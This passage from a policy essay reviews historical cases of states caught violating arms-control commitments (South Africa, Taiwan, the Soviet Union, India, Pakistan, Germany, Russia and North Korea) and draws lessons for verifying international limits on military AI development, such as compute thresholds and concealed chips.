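The significant quantity is harder to adapt to AI than the conversion time. The IAEA could keep its 8 kg threshold for plutonium for decades because plutonium does not become more explosive. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training about three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 9,000 chips today would need about 1,000 in two years for a run of the same length. A fixed limit on compute would therefore permit more dangerous models every year, while repeatedly lowering the limit would require inspectors to find smaller and smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) argues that finding hidden chips is the first part of enforcement to become unworkable as the compute needed for a violation shrinks.

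Installing chips can also shorten the time a state would need to catch up, even if it trains no new models. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a pause in AI development during which countries keep installing chips. The gap between the leader's models and the follower's stays the same, so the situation looks stable, but the follower would need less and less time to catch up if it broke the agreement. Inspectors who compared only the models would overestimate how long they had to respond. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of open research questions, raises the more extreme possibility that a country with AI systems that can do AI research might break out very quickly even with limited compute.

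Finally, a model may keep improving after its training ends. Daley notes that a model can gain new abilities when it gets more compute to reason with, and tests by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) support him. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) estimates the longest hacking tasks, measured in hours of skilled human work, that a model can complete 80 per cent of the time. When AISI raised the limit on the text a model could process per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, or fragments of words, its estimate for the leading models rose from about 2 hours to 14 without any retraining. Extra compute soon stopped helping on a set of health questions, which AISI attributes to the difficulty of checking one's own work on them. An inspector who tested a military hacking model with a low token limit could judge it too weak to matter, even though its owner could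 get it past the feared threshold the same day by letting it run for longer.

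## When has a state backed down after being found out?

Finding a weapons program early gives other governments time to act, but they still have to get the state running it to stop. South Africa, Taiwan, the Soviet Union and India each gave something up after being found out, but only Taiwan gave up a whole weapons program as a result.

### A test site in the Kalahari

In 1977 South Africa was preparing for a nuclear test at Vastrap, in the Kalahari Desert. The country's Atomic Energy Board had drilled two shafts there, the deeper one to 391 metres, according to Kelley (2020), in *A Technical Retrospective of the Former South African Nuclear Weapon Programme*. Kelley, an American weapons engineer, examined the remains of the program for the IAEA in 1993. The board had no highly enriched uranium yet, so it planned to begin with a dry run, using a bomb that contained depleted uranium, which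 cannot explode. Barletta and Ellington (1999), in *South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, date the country's first highly enriched uranium to January 1978 and say that the board meant to hold a real test later that year.

A Soviet satellite photographed South Africa's nuclear test site in the Kalahari on 3 and 4 July 1977, and Moscow then sent a second satellite, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Geolocating the Kalahari Test Site* (2015). On 6 August the Soviet embassy in Washington delivered a letter from the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, asking for "energetic efforts" to keep South Africa from getting the bomb, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Dieter Gerhardt, a South African officer who spied for the Soviet Union, later said that Moscow had learned of the site from him. Bidgood and Potter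 report in *Cold War Lessons for Contemporary U.S.-Russian Nonproliferation Cooperation* that the first American satellite images of the site date from 4 July, a month before Brezhnev's letter. They do not yet know when anyone analysed the images, so the United States may have held the evidence for weeks without noticing it.

Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, a State Department memorandum of 13 August, thought South Africa had probably built a test site but expected no information soon that would settle the question. He recommended that the United States ask to inspect the site anyway, give South Africa only a few days to reply and threaten to end all nuclear cooperation if it refused. He wanted France to join in this if possible, because it was the main supplier of South Africa's nuclear power program. Farley thought it highly unlikely that South Africa would let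 inspectors into a real test site. He could accept South Africa dismantling the site without admitting its purpose, provided that it also renounced testing, opened all its nuclear facilities to inspectors and joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

President Carter's chief aim was to prevent a test, and the White House did not insist on dismantlement. Drawing on the archive's documents, Pierce (2023) reports in *Turns Out We Came Closer Than We Knew* that the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, rejected such a demand as "too much to ask". Carter wrote "Let them save face" on a memo, referring to the possibility that the South Africans would have to lie about what they had planned.

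Washington first approached South Africa in private, but it wanted assurances it could make public. Officials at the State Department (1977) were particularly hopeful of getting them because a conference against apartheid was opening in Lagos on 22 August. On 23 August Carter publicly urged South Africa to put its nuclear program under international safeguards, as the South African Embassy in the US (1977) reported to Pretoria. On 26 August the South African Department of Foreign Affairs (1977) sent its embassies a denial that the Kalahari site was for testing explosives.

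By Kelley's account, a small aeroplane flew over the site one day, and the next evening the government ordered the test party back to base. The party took the site apart overnight and buried much of the equipment in case foreign inspectors came. Kelley dates the departure to September, while Barletta and Ellington place the planned dry run in August. South Africa later covered the shafts with concrete slabs.

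American intelligence had not expected pressure to achieve even this much. Brzezinski (1977), in *Assessment of South African Intentions to Test a Nuclear Device*, told Carter on 22 August that the agencies foresaw no circumstances that would end the weapons program, and no credible Western threat that could prevent a test once South Africa's leaders had decided on one. The agencies were right about the program, but they had wrongly assumed that South Africa could test within weeks. It had no material for a real bomb and would have none until January.

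South Africa could give up the test without losing much, because it was building a gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another. Kelley notes that experts widely agree such a simple design needs no nuclear test. The threat to end nuclear cooperation didn't endanger the bomb itself, since South Africa mined its own uranium and had developed its own way of enriching it. The United States had also used up some of its leverage. Rabinowitz, in *Interview with former South African Foreign Minister R.F. "Pik" Botha*, recounts that Washington had suspended fuel for South Africa's research reactor in 1975, and that scrutiny in Congress the following year drove South Africa to buy its power reactors from France.

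South Africa's weapons program became harder to detect after its test site was exposed. The government blamed the scientists for poor security and moved the bomb work to Armscor, the state arms manufacturer, which built a new plant called Circle inside a vehicle-testing centre. In 1978, American agencies concluded in the Director of Central Intelligence's *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that South Africa had probably changed its plans for the test site because of the exposure. They expected it to keep designing weapons, if necessary in secret after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and noted that the capped shafts were still deep enough for a small test.

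Armscor finished its first deliverable prototype in 1982. A dummy test then revealed a serious safety defect, which according to Kelley took the engineers until 1988 to fix. The defect delayed the arsenal far longer than anything the United States did. South Africa eventually built six complete devices and left a seventh unfinished.

South Africa's leaders also saw that foreign scrutiny could be useful. Their strategy, which dates from 1978, was to keep the country's capability ambiguous, reveal it privately to powers such as the United States if a threat grew, and hold a test if that brought no help. Rabinowitz cites the view that American efforts to prevent the 1977 test gave them reason to think this would work. In 1981 the foreign minister, Pik Botha, promised President Reagan that South Africa would never test without warning. Botha believed that Reagan let French fuel reach the country's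 new power station in return, although Rabinowitz says it is hard to tell how much the promise contributed.

In 1988 Armscor put a building over one of the shafts and checked the shaft's condition. When IAEA inspectors arrived five years later, their hosts had placed a stand for draining engine oil over the hole and told them the building was a garage. Botha says he blocked a proposal to test around 1988 by threatening to resign, but nobody has confirmed his story. President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle the weapons in 1989, twelve years after the exposure, when the war in Angola had stopped and apartheid was nearing its end.

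### Taiwan's repeated promises

Taiwan depended on American protection against China, so the United States had far more leverage over it than over South Africa, but still had to confront it repeatedly. Taiwan's program centred on the military-controlled Institute for Nuclear Energy Research (INER) and a research reactor that Canada sold to Taiwan in 1969. The United States estimated in 1972 that the reactor could supply enough plutonium for two weapons a year. Taiwan could not use that plutonium without a reprocessing plant, and its attempts to get one repeatedly exposed the program.

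Burr (1999), in *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976*, describes Taiwan's attempt to buy a plant from a German firm in early 1973. After a West German diplomat mentioned the talks, the United States objected to both governments. The West German foreign ministry put pressure on the firm, which withdrew, and a day later Taiwan said it had decided against buying a plant. That November, its foreign minister assured American visitors that the idea was "definitely dropped".

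By the summer of 1976, American embassies were reporting new negotiations by Taiwan for a reprocessing plant, and an IAEA inspection had raised suspicions of secret work at INER. *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) follows the confrontation through declassified cables. American diplomats had raised the matter privately before a *Washington Post* article made the suspicions public in August. In September they demanded that no reprocessing take place on the island. Taiwan promised to "henceforth not engage in any activities relating to reprocessing", and Premier Chiang Ching-kuo gave the ambassador a personal assurance, followed by a public statement.

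The promise lasted about four months at most. In January 1977 the State Department learned that INER was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing technology. A team of American experts inspected the institute and explained which research the United States now objected to. INER's leaders then "sat in deep silence for several minutes". Soon afterwards an official, probably an IAEA inspector, reported that the reactor's fuel pond had an exit port the agency was not monitoring. Someone could have removed spent fuel through it unseen, although inspectors had found no evidence that anyone had.

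The Carter administration concluded that specific pledges were not enough. In March it demanded that Taiwan suspend the reactor, hand over its plutonium, end work leading to weapons-usable materials and drop any project that the United States judged useful for a bomb. Chiang gave in, and Taiwan shut down the reactor and closed INER's hot laboratory, a shielded facility where technicians could have extracted small amounts of plutonium. Only a few INER officials knew the real reason, and the government told the rest that the shutdown was for routine maintenance.

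The reactor was allowed to restart in 1978, under American conditions. That summer another visiting team found signs of a secret uranium enrichment program at a different military institute, whose director had not wanted the team to come. Chiang, more annoyed than the ambassador had ever seen him, complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", but within a week he promised in writing that his government had no intention of developing nuclear weapons.

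Taiwan tolerated the inspections because it needed American support. Burr calls the United States Taiwan's "strategic protector" and points out that Washington could not have sent such teams to India or Pakistan. The United States also sold Taiwan its power reactors, and a 1978 law allowed it to suspend nuclear exports to a country that broke its agreements. Taiwan was also easy to watch, because foreign diplomats and members of Taiwan's own elite passed on what they knew, and the CIA recruited agents inside its nuclear establishment.

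The same dependence helps explain why the promises did not hold. Taiwan's leaders wanted a bomb partly because they feared that American protection would not last, and the United States was preparing to recognise their enemy in Beijing. The ambassador warned in 1977 that Taiwan's behaviour would depend on how secure it felt. At the start of 1979, Washington broke off formal relations and gave notice that it would end the defence treaty. A senior official then told a symposium in Taipei that Taiwan "need not keep the promise strictly and suffer". Others at the event opposed him, and an American team that May found INER's staff highly cooperative.

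Taiwan's 1976 promise ruled out reprocessing but left the reactor, the laboratory and the scientists in place, under officers who had never wanted to stop. In inspection-game terms, Taiwan faced a large penalty but kept most of what it had built, so it could wait and try again.

Taiwan did so in the 1980s. In January 1988 INER's deputy director, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, reportedly a CIA agent, disappeared with his family while on holiday. (Burr's earlier article dates his flight to 1987.) Soon afterwards American officials visited INER and discovered a hot cell, a shielded chamber for handling highly radioactive material. Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium, but the cell violated its earlier promises. The Reagan administration made Taiwan dismantle the cell, shut down the reactor that was its source of plutonium, and renounce weapons research again, this time in a memorandum for President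 Lee Teng-hui to sign.

Technical experts made visits for ten years, but they did not prevent the last attempt or, as far as the declassified documents show, uncover it before Chang left. The visits may still have slowed it down, since Taiwan had to build in secret at an institute that Americans could ask to enter.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Soviet Union did not depend on American protection, and it kept building a prohibited radar for years after the United States caught it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each country's defences against the other's missiles. Each could put new early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outwards, because a large radar further inland might also guide interceptors. Large radars take years to build, so the rule would also give each side plenty of warning if the other began preparing a nationwide defence.

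In July 1983 American analysts found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It stood about 750 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across thousands of kilometres of Soviet territory. The United States raised the matter privately in the consultative commission of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and in January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that the radar was almost certainly a violation. The Soviet government replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed.

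Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985. In a December 1986 note, Soviet officials privately acknowledged that the Krasnoyarsk radar broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but their government did not offer to dismantle it. The government let three members of the US Congress visit the site in 1987, tried to trade the radar for limits on American radars in Greenland and Britain, and later proposed turning it into an international space centre. Construction had halted by 1988, before the radar was finished.

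The Reagan administration said in August 1988 that it would not conclude a strategic arms treaty while the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk stood. In September 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Americans that his government would dismantle it without conditions. In October he admitted to the Soviet legislature that the radar, which he compared in size to an Egyptian pyramid, had openly violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth, although officials had put the main point in writing almost three years earlier.

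The American refusal only partly explains why the Soviet Union backed down. Soviet officials had acknowledged the violation, and construction had stopped, before the United States stated its condition so firmly in 1988. Earlier Soviet leaders had faced the same accusation and kept building, but Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, and an unfinished radar that blocked both was worth little to him. His change of policy was not enough by itself, because for almost three years it produced only partial concessions. American negotiators could reject these because Gorbachev wanted a strategic arms treaty. They did not make every agreement depend on the radar, and the two countries signed a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles in December 1987 while it was still standing.

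Trachtenberg uses the radar as evidence that exposure achieved nothing. This is fair as a judgement on deterrence, since the Soviet Union started the project despite American satellites and continued it after the United States complained. But the radar never went into operation, and the United States could not have made demands about it without discovering it. Exposure had little effect until a Soviet leader wanted something that the United States could withhold.

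The Soviet Union gave up only the Krasnoyarsk radar and kept the rest of its early-warning network. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, so no rule prohibited Russia from putting a new early-warning radar into service in the same region in 2017.

### Two attempts at Pokhran

In late 1995 American satellites photographed what looked like preparations for a nuclear test at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, where India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974. The American ambassador, Frank Wisner, privately showed Indian officials a satellite image, and the *New York Times* reported the activity on 15 December. President Clinton telephoned the prime minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao. India denied that it was planning a test, and none took place.

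The threat behind these approaches was mostly economic. A 1994 American law required sanctions against any country that exploded a nuclear device, other than the five recognised nuclear powers. The sanctions included opposing loans from international lenders. India had been through a severe balance-of-payments crisis in 1991 and needed foreign capital. It is uncertain how much the threat mattered, because accounts differ on whether Rao had decided to test or only wanted to keep the option open.

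Whatever Rao intended, the engineers still had their shafts, their devices and a good idea of what had given them away. India also operated its own imaging satellites, so its specialists understood what satellite images could show. When the Bharatiya Janata Party took office in March 1998 and ordered a test, the army worked mainly at night and returned its machinery to the same places before morning. Soldiers covered the cables and shaped the excavated sand to look windblown. Scientists travelled under false names and wore army uniforms at the site. Few ministers knew of the plan, so few people could leak it.

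India exploded five nuclear devices, on 11 and 13 May, and American officials learned of the first tests from the Indian government's announcement. Satellites had reportedly recorded some signs in the last hours, but no analyst had been told to expect a test. A review by the retired admiral David Jeremiah found that American officials had also assumed the new Indian government would be as cautious as they would have been in its place. They assumed this even though the governing party had promised in its election manifesto to give India nuclear weapons.

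Earlier detection might not have stopped this government. The sanctions that Rao had faced in 1995 were still in the law, and his successors tested anyway. The United States imposed the sanctions and lifted most of them within about three years. But because India concealed its preparations, the United States could not repeat its approach of 1995, when an ambassador showed India a photograph in time for the test to be postponed. Showing the photograph probably helped to delay that test, but it also helped India hide the next one.

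### A test, a facility or a program

The exposed governments gave up roughly what others pressed them to give up, and seldom more.

| Case | What other governments pressed for | What ended | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, 1977 | No test; inspections of all nuclear facilities | The planned test | Enrichment and bomb-building, better hidden |
| Taiwan, 1976 | No reprocessing | At most the deal then under discussion | The reactor, the laboratory and the search for suppliers |
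| Taiwan, 1977 | A complete change in nuclear research | The hot laboratory; the reactor for some months | Suspicious research, possibly including enrichment |
| Taiwan, 1988 | Closure of the reactor and hot cell | The weapons program's route to plutonium | The scientists' knowledge |
| Soviet Union, 1983–89 | Dismantling of the radar | The radar | The rest of the early-warning network |
| India, 1995 | No test | The test, for about two and a half years | The weapons program and the test site |

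A test is the easiest of these to give up, because it is a single event that a government can postpone without dismissing anyone or admitting anything. South Africa and India could keep building weapons without one. A facility is harder to give up, but other states can see that it is gone, and rebuilding it takes years. To end Taiwan's program, the United States had to remove the reactor that all the bomb work depended on. It succeeded twelve years after Taiwan's 1976 promise, when it had an agent inside the institute and Taiwan's government was in no position to refuse.

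Military AI programs have some equivalents of a test, such as a public trial of a drone swarm, and a state could cancel one just as easily. An equivalent of Taiwan's reactor is harder to find. The closest is a large cluster of chips, but only while a model is still in training.

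## When has a state carried on after being found out?

The Soviet Union, Pakistan, Germany, Russia and North Korea all continued weapons programs after other governments discovered them. Western governments argued for years over whether the Soviet Union had broken a treaty. The United States knew about Pakistan's program and had reasons to tolerate it. The victors of the First World War grew tired of disciplining Germany. The United States had little it could withhold from Russia. North Korea froze part of its program for eight years and resumed it when the agreement behind the freeze collapsed.

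### The anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk

An anthrax outbreak that began in April 1979 killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Most of them had lived or worked downwind of a military compound. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbade the Soviet Union to develop or stockpile germs as weapons. When the United States asked about the outbreak in March 1980, Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals.

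Outsiders could not easily disprove this, because anthrax does infect livestock in the region and people can catch it from infected meat. Inhaled spores cause a different form of the disease, but the evidence of which form the victims had was in autopsies and hospital records, many of which the KGB had taken away. American intelligence agencies suspected an accident at the compound. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the CIA on the case, thought for years that the Soviet explanation was plausible. He could not investigate on site until 1992, when Russia let him and his colleagues visit. In 1994, fifteen years after the deaths, they published their finding that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running downwind from the compound, in the first days of April 1979.

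The wording of the convention also helped the Soviet Union. It allows a state to keep germs for protective or peaceful purposes and provides no inspectors to check what they are for. A government can complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Much of the secret program belonged to Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian maker of medicines and used fermenters and freeze-dryers, as a real vaccine maker would. Roberts suspects that, when there is doubt of this kind, some governments find it more convenient to argue with the United States about its evidence than to join it in punishing a violator.

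In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to Paris. He described a Soviet biological weapons program that employed many thousands of people and was developing, among other things, plague that antibiotics could not cure. Western agencies had known of some of the buildings for years without being sure what went on inside them, and his account settled the question for Britain and the United States.

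The two governments kept this quiet because they were negotiating with Mikhail Gorbachev over German unification and large weapons cuts, and they feared that a public scandal would weaken him. Their ambassadors protested privately in May 1990, and Margaret Thatcher and President Bush each raised the matter with Gorbachev soon afterwards. Soviet officials denied the accusation but agreed to visits. In January 1991 British and American experts toured four Biopreparat sites, where they saw chambers for testing aerosols and more production capacity than they thought a defensive program could need. Their hosts gave an innocent explanation for each item. The experts left convinced that the program was offensive, but it continued after their visit.

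Russia's new president, Boris Yeltsin, had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. He admitted to the program in early 1992 and banned it in April. In September Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to open biological sites to each other. They exchanged visits to civilian sites in 1993 and 1994 but could not agree on rules for visiting military ones, and the process lapsed a couple of years later. Russia never opened its main military laboratories. The civilian half of the program shrank in the 1990s, largely because the state could no longer pay for it. Since 2021 the US State Department has said that Russia still has an offensive biological weapons program, which Russia denies.

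Of the programs here, the Soviet biological weapons program looks most like a military AI program, because visitors could see the equipment and still not know what it was for. An insider like Vladimir Pasechnik could tell them, but he didn't come forward until ten years after the 1979 Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

### An ally with a bomb program

Pakistan's enrichment program was much less ambiguous. In April 1979 President Carter cut off most aid to Pakistan because it was building a plant to enrich uranium. In December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the United States came to arm the Afghan resistance through Pakistan. The Reagan administration obtained a waiver from Congress and in 1981 offered Pakistan $3.2 billion in aid over six years.

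In 1985 Congress tried to limit the damage with a law that allowed aid only if the president certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. Presidents Reagan and Bush signed the certificate every year through 1989, despite mounting intelligence about the program. Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush declined to sign, and most aid stopped again, but by then Pakistan could build a bomb. It tested several in May 1998. The United States had more to withhold from Pakistan than it ever had from South Africa, but for ten years it chose to use that influence on the war in Afghanistan instead of the nuclear program.

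### The victors of 1918

After the First World War, the Versailles Treaty limited the German army to 100,000 men and banned it from having tanks, heavy artillery, chemical weapons, military aircraft or a general staff. The treaty also banned the navy from having submarines. Allied control commissions could send inspectors anywhere in Germany as often as they wanted, and the Allies had an army in the country.

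The case study by the National Institute for Public Policy describes how Germany got round the rules. The army renamed its general staff the Troops Office. Its liaison committee, set up to help the inspectors, mostly obstructed them and warned factories of "surprise" visits. The arms maker Krupp designed tanks that it called tractors, and developed guns and armoured vehicles at plants in Sweden and the Netherlands. German designers also built submarines for foreign navies and took part in the sea trials. The treaty did not cover weapons that German firms made abroad, so some of this was legal. Almost 1,000 German pilots, mechanics and engineers trained at a secret base in the Soviet Union, and the new state airline, Lufthansa, provided cover for the air force at home.

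The inspectors missed some of these activities but discovered many others, and at first the Allies acted on the findings. In 1920 they threatened to occupy more German territory, and Germany quickly met most of their demands. A second ultimatum in 1921 also worked. In December 1924 the control commission reported that Germany had rebuilt its general staff, was training illegal recruits and held too many weapons. The Allies therefore kept their troops in the northern Rhineland, which they had been due to leave the following month.

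Germany responded by proposing a security pact, which led to the Locarno treaties of October 1925. These guaranteed Germany's borders with France and Belgium. The Allies never seriously made the pact conditional on disarmament, and they left the northern Rhineland at the end of January 1926 with most of the violations unresolved. In December 1926 Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of the German government, described the evasions to parliament. The Allies already knew nearly all of it. They carried on with their plans and disbanded the control commissions at the end of January 1927.

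Britain and France had never fully agreed on how strictly to enforce the treaty. France wanted it enforced to the letter. Many people in Britain thought the terms too harsh, and the government worried more about communism and French dominance than about the German army. After its unhappy occupation of the Ruhr in 1923, France felt unable to act alone, and by 1926 it was also tired. The institute thinks Britain was probably right that a long occupation would have destabilised Germany, although the British expected the communists to benefit.

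Inspection had still slowed Germany down, even when nobody punished it, because it had to hide the work or do it in Sweden. Once the inspectors had left, Krupp moved its secret design office back to its main works in Essen, and research and production sped up. But the army only needed to keep its designs, trained men and factories until a government that wanted to use them took power.

Hitler's government rearmed in secret for two years and then, in March 1935, announced an air force and an army of 500,000 men. From then on Hitler wanted other countries to know about his weapons, and he exaggerated them. The Allies protested, but in June Britain signed an agreement that let Germany build a navy, including submarines, of up to 35 per cent of the British navy's tonnage. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, France was ready to respond only if Britain joined in,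 and Britain referred the matter to the League of Nations. France had greatly overestimated the German force. The institute cites a consensus among historians that military action would have succeeded quickly because the force was weak.

### A missile tested in two halves

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, whatever warhead they carried. Each side could inspect the other's sites until May 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*. After that, the United States had to rely on satellites and other intelligence.

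Russia began developing a missile in the forbidden range, the 9M729, probably by the mid-2000s. Daniel Coats, then the US Director of National Intelligence, explained in 2018 how Russia had disguised it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* summarises his account. The treaty did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft, and it let a country test these from a fixed launcher on land. Russia first fired the 9M729 well over 500 km from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 km from a mobile one. Each test could be legal by itself, but together they gave Russia a long-range missile that it could fire from a truck. A state could divide an AI project similarly, by openly training a permitted general model and then quietly adapting it.

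Russia first tested the missile in 2008, according to *Russia's Compliance with the INF Treaty* (Woolf, 2014). American officials began telling Congress of their concerns in late 2011, raised them with Moscow in 2013 and publicly declared a violation in July 2014. Russia finished its flight tests by 2015 and apparently deployed the first missiles in December 2016. An American general confirmed the deployment the following March. Deployment therefore came eight years after the first test and more than three years after the first American protest. This was far more warning than the ten days it might take to turn plutonium metal into bomb parts.

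Russia's answers changed as the United States revealed more. At first it denied that the missile existed and complained that Washington had offered no details. After the United States published the missile's Russian name in late 2017, Russia acknowledged the 9M729 but said it had never flown a prohibited distance. A deputy foreign minister later put its longest flight at less than 480 km. Russia also made accusations of its own, for example that American missile defence launchers in Romania could fire cruise missiles. In January 2019 it offered to demonstrate the 9M729's range if the United States would show that the launchers could not be converted. The United States refused and insisted that Russia destroy the missiles. Russia then displayed a launch canister to foreign military attachés and said the missile was longer than its predecessor because it had a bigger warhead. American and NATO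 officials stayed away because seeing the canister would not let them determine the missile's range.

The United States had few ways to make Russia give up the missile. The Obama administration considered economic and military responses but mostly kept talking. In December 2017 the Trump administration penalised companies that had worked on the missile and began research on an American equivalent. It promised to stop both if Russia complied. Neither measure seems to have troubled Russia much. Russia had resented the treaty for years, because China and other neighbours could build missiles that the treaty barred Russia from building. Arms Control Wonk's *How the INF Treaty died* dates a Russian hint about leaving the treaty to 2005.

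A threat to abandon the treaty was therefore weak. Woolf had noted in 2014 that Russia might carry on and hope that the United States would withdraw and free it from the limits. The United States did so on 2 August 2019. Taheran collected politicians' reactions at the time. Jim Cooper, a Democratic congressman, said that Trump was rewarding the cheats, and compared him to a teacher who finds a student cheating and then decides the test doesn't count. NATO blamed Russia alone and said that a treaty kept by only one side could not last. Both had a point. Leaving restored the balance, because the United States had been bound by limits that Russia ignored, but Iklé had doubted sixty years earlier that restoring the balance would deter anyone.

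James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that Russia's violation of the INF Treaty would not give it a significant military advantage. The missile involved, the 9M729, has since become useful. Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025) reports a Ukrainian official's statement that Russia had fired it at Ukraine 23 times since August 2025, after two launches in 2022. One missile reportedly flew 1,200 km, two and a half times the limit Russia had claimed for it. Analysts put its maximum range at up to 2,500 km, according to The Moscow Times' *Kyiv Says Russia Using Missile That Sank INF Treaty Against Ukraine* (2025). According to Ukrainian intelligence, cited in Altman and Rogoway's *Russia Is Now Using Longer-Range Iskander Ballistic Missiles* (2026), Russia has also extended the range of its Iskander ballistic missile,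 which will make the launchers harder for Ukraine to hunt.

### North Korea's eight-year freeze

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 because the Soviet Union required it to do so before selling it power reactors. It put off the required inspections for more than six years. In May 1992 it declared its nuclear material to the IAEA, including 90 grams of plutonium, or about 1 per cent of a significant quantity.

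North Korea said it had separated plutonium from spent fuel once, in 1990, but inspectors soon found that this could not be right. They wiped dust from the equipment at its nuclear centre in Yongbyon and measured how much of the plutonium had decayed into another element, americium, which shows how long ago someone separated it. The samples pointed to several separations over several years. American satellite photographs also showed two undeclared sites that seemed to hold waste from the separations. In February 1993 the IAEA's board demanded a special inspection of both sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect.

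Despite the refusal, the board found North Korea in noncompliance that spring. Carlson, the head of Australia's nuclear safeguards office, explains in *Defining Noncompliance* that the IAEA does not have to prove that a bomb program exists. If a state has failed to declare significant nuclear material and the material's purpose is unclear, the state has to show that the purpose was peaceful. Carlson expects any state that faces obvious exposure to keep inspectors out and argue over whether lack of cooperation counts as a violation. A lower standard of proof lets the agency warn other governments in time, but they still have to act on the warning.

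In 1994 the Clinton administration had no good options for stopping North Korea's nuclear program. That spring North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon, which contained enough plutonium for roughly five bombs once extracted. It unloaded them in a way that destroyed the evidence of how much plutonium it had made before. The administration considered attacking Yongbyon, but a war might have caused hundreds of thousands of casualties. Few allies supported even economic sanctions, which North Korea had threatened to answer with force.

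The two countries instead signed the Agreed Framework in October 1994. North Korea agreed to stop its reactor, stop building two larger ones and close its reprocessing plant, all under IAEA monitoring, and to dismantle them later. In return, an international consortium would build it two power reactors of a type less suited to making bombs, and the United States would arrange deliveries of heavy fuel oil and ease trade restrictions. The special inspection would wait until construction of the new reactors was well under way.

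The freeze under this agreement did a good deal, even though North Korea was being paid to meet obligations it already had. The National Institute for Public Policy makes this point about payment, and treats the agreement as one turn of a cycle in which North Korea cheated, received concessions and cheated again. But for eight years North Korea made no plutonium at Yongbyon, and the fuel rods sat in sealed cans that inspectors could check. The CIA estimated in 2002 that the two larger reactors would have produced about 275 kg of plutonium a year, or 34 significant quantities, but North Korea never finished either of them. By December 2005 the United States, Japan and South Korea had contributed about $2.4 billion to the consortium, most of it from South Korea.

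The freeze left North Korea with its scientists, its reactor and its fuel rods, so it was a pause in the sense used earlier. In practice it also did not cover the whole program, because North Korea was secretly learning to enrich uranium. The agreement ruled this out by reaffirming an earlier promise to South Korea. In October 2002 an American delegation confronted North Korean officials, who admitted it, according to the Americans, but later denied having any enrichment program. The consortium stopped the fuel oil shipments that December. North Korea broke the IAEA's seals, expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. China kept the Security Council from considering whether the withdrawal was legal. North Korea then extracted the plutonium from the stored fuel rods, and in October 2006 it tested a bomb.

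The United States had detected a real violation, uranium enrichment, but its response removed the limits on North Korea's plutonium, the part of the program closest to a weapon. In 2002, the plutonium in the fuel rods was months away from use. Outsiders doubted for years that North Korea could enrich much uranium, until it showed an American scientist a hall with 2,000 centrifuges in 2010. The United States might have kept the freeze going while it argued about enrichment, though nobody can know whether North Korea would have agreed. The consortium was also years behind on the reactors it had promised, so both sides had reasons to think the other was breaking the agreement.

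Later negotiations followed a similar pattern. In 2005 North Korea again promised to give up its weapons, and the United States later released $25 million in frozen North Korean funds and dropped some sanctions to keep the talks going. North Korea disabled part of Yongbyon but refused the verification the United States wanted, and it expelled the inspectors again in April 2009. The Security Council first imposed sanctions after the missile tests of July 2006, more than thirteen years after the IAEA's finding. China, which by 2017 accounted for over 90 per cent of North Korea's trade, did not enforce the sanctions strictly because it feared the regime would collapse.

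### Who cares more?

In a 2018 study, the National Institute for Public Policy asked the same twelve questions about each of four cases. Only one, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, ended in restored compliance without a war. The institute concluded that differences in stakes and resolve "may be the most critical determinants" of the outcome. Germany wanted to be a great power again, and North Korea's rulers believed their survival depended on the bomb. Britain and France mainly wanted to stop arguing with Germany. The 9M729 fits this pattern, since Russia wanted the missile and the American defence secretary did not think it mattered much militarily.

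The study's other conclusions are less secure. It finds that authoritarian governments are more likely to cheat, but Weimar Germany, which cheated, was a democracy, and the study examines no government that complied. According to the study, its cases may be a skewed sample, but agreements nobody violated are rare. It also finds bilateral agreements easier to enforce than multilateral ones, based on the radar case. A year after the study was published, the INF Treaty, which was bilateral in practice, collapsed over a violation that had continued despite five years of American complaints.

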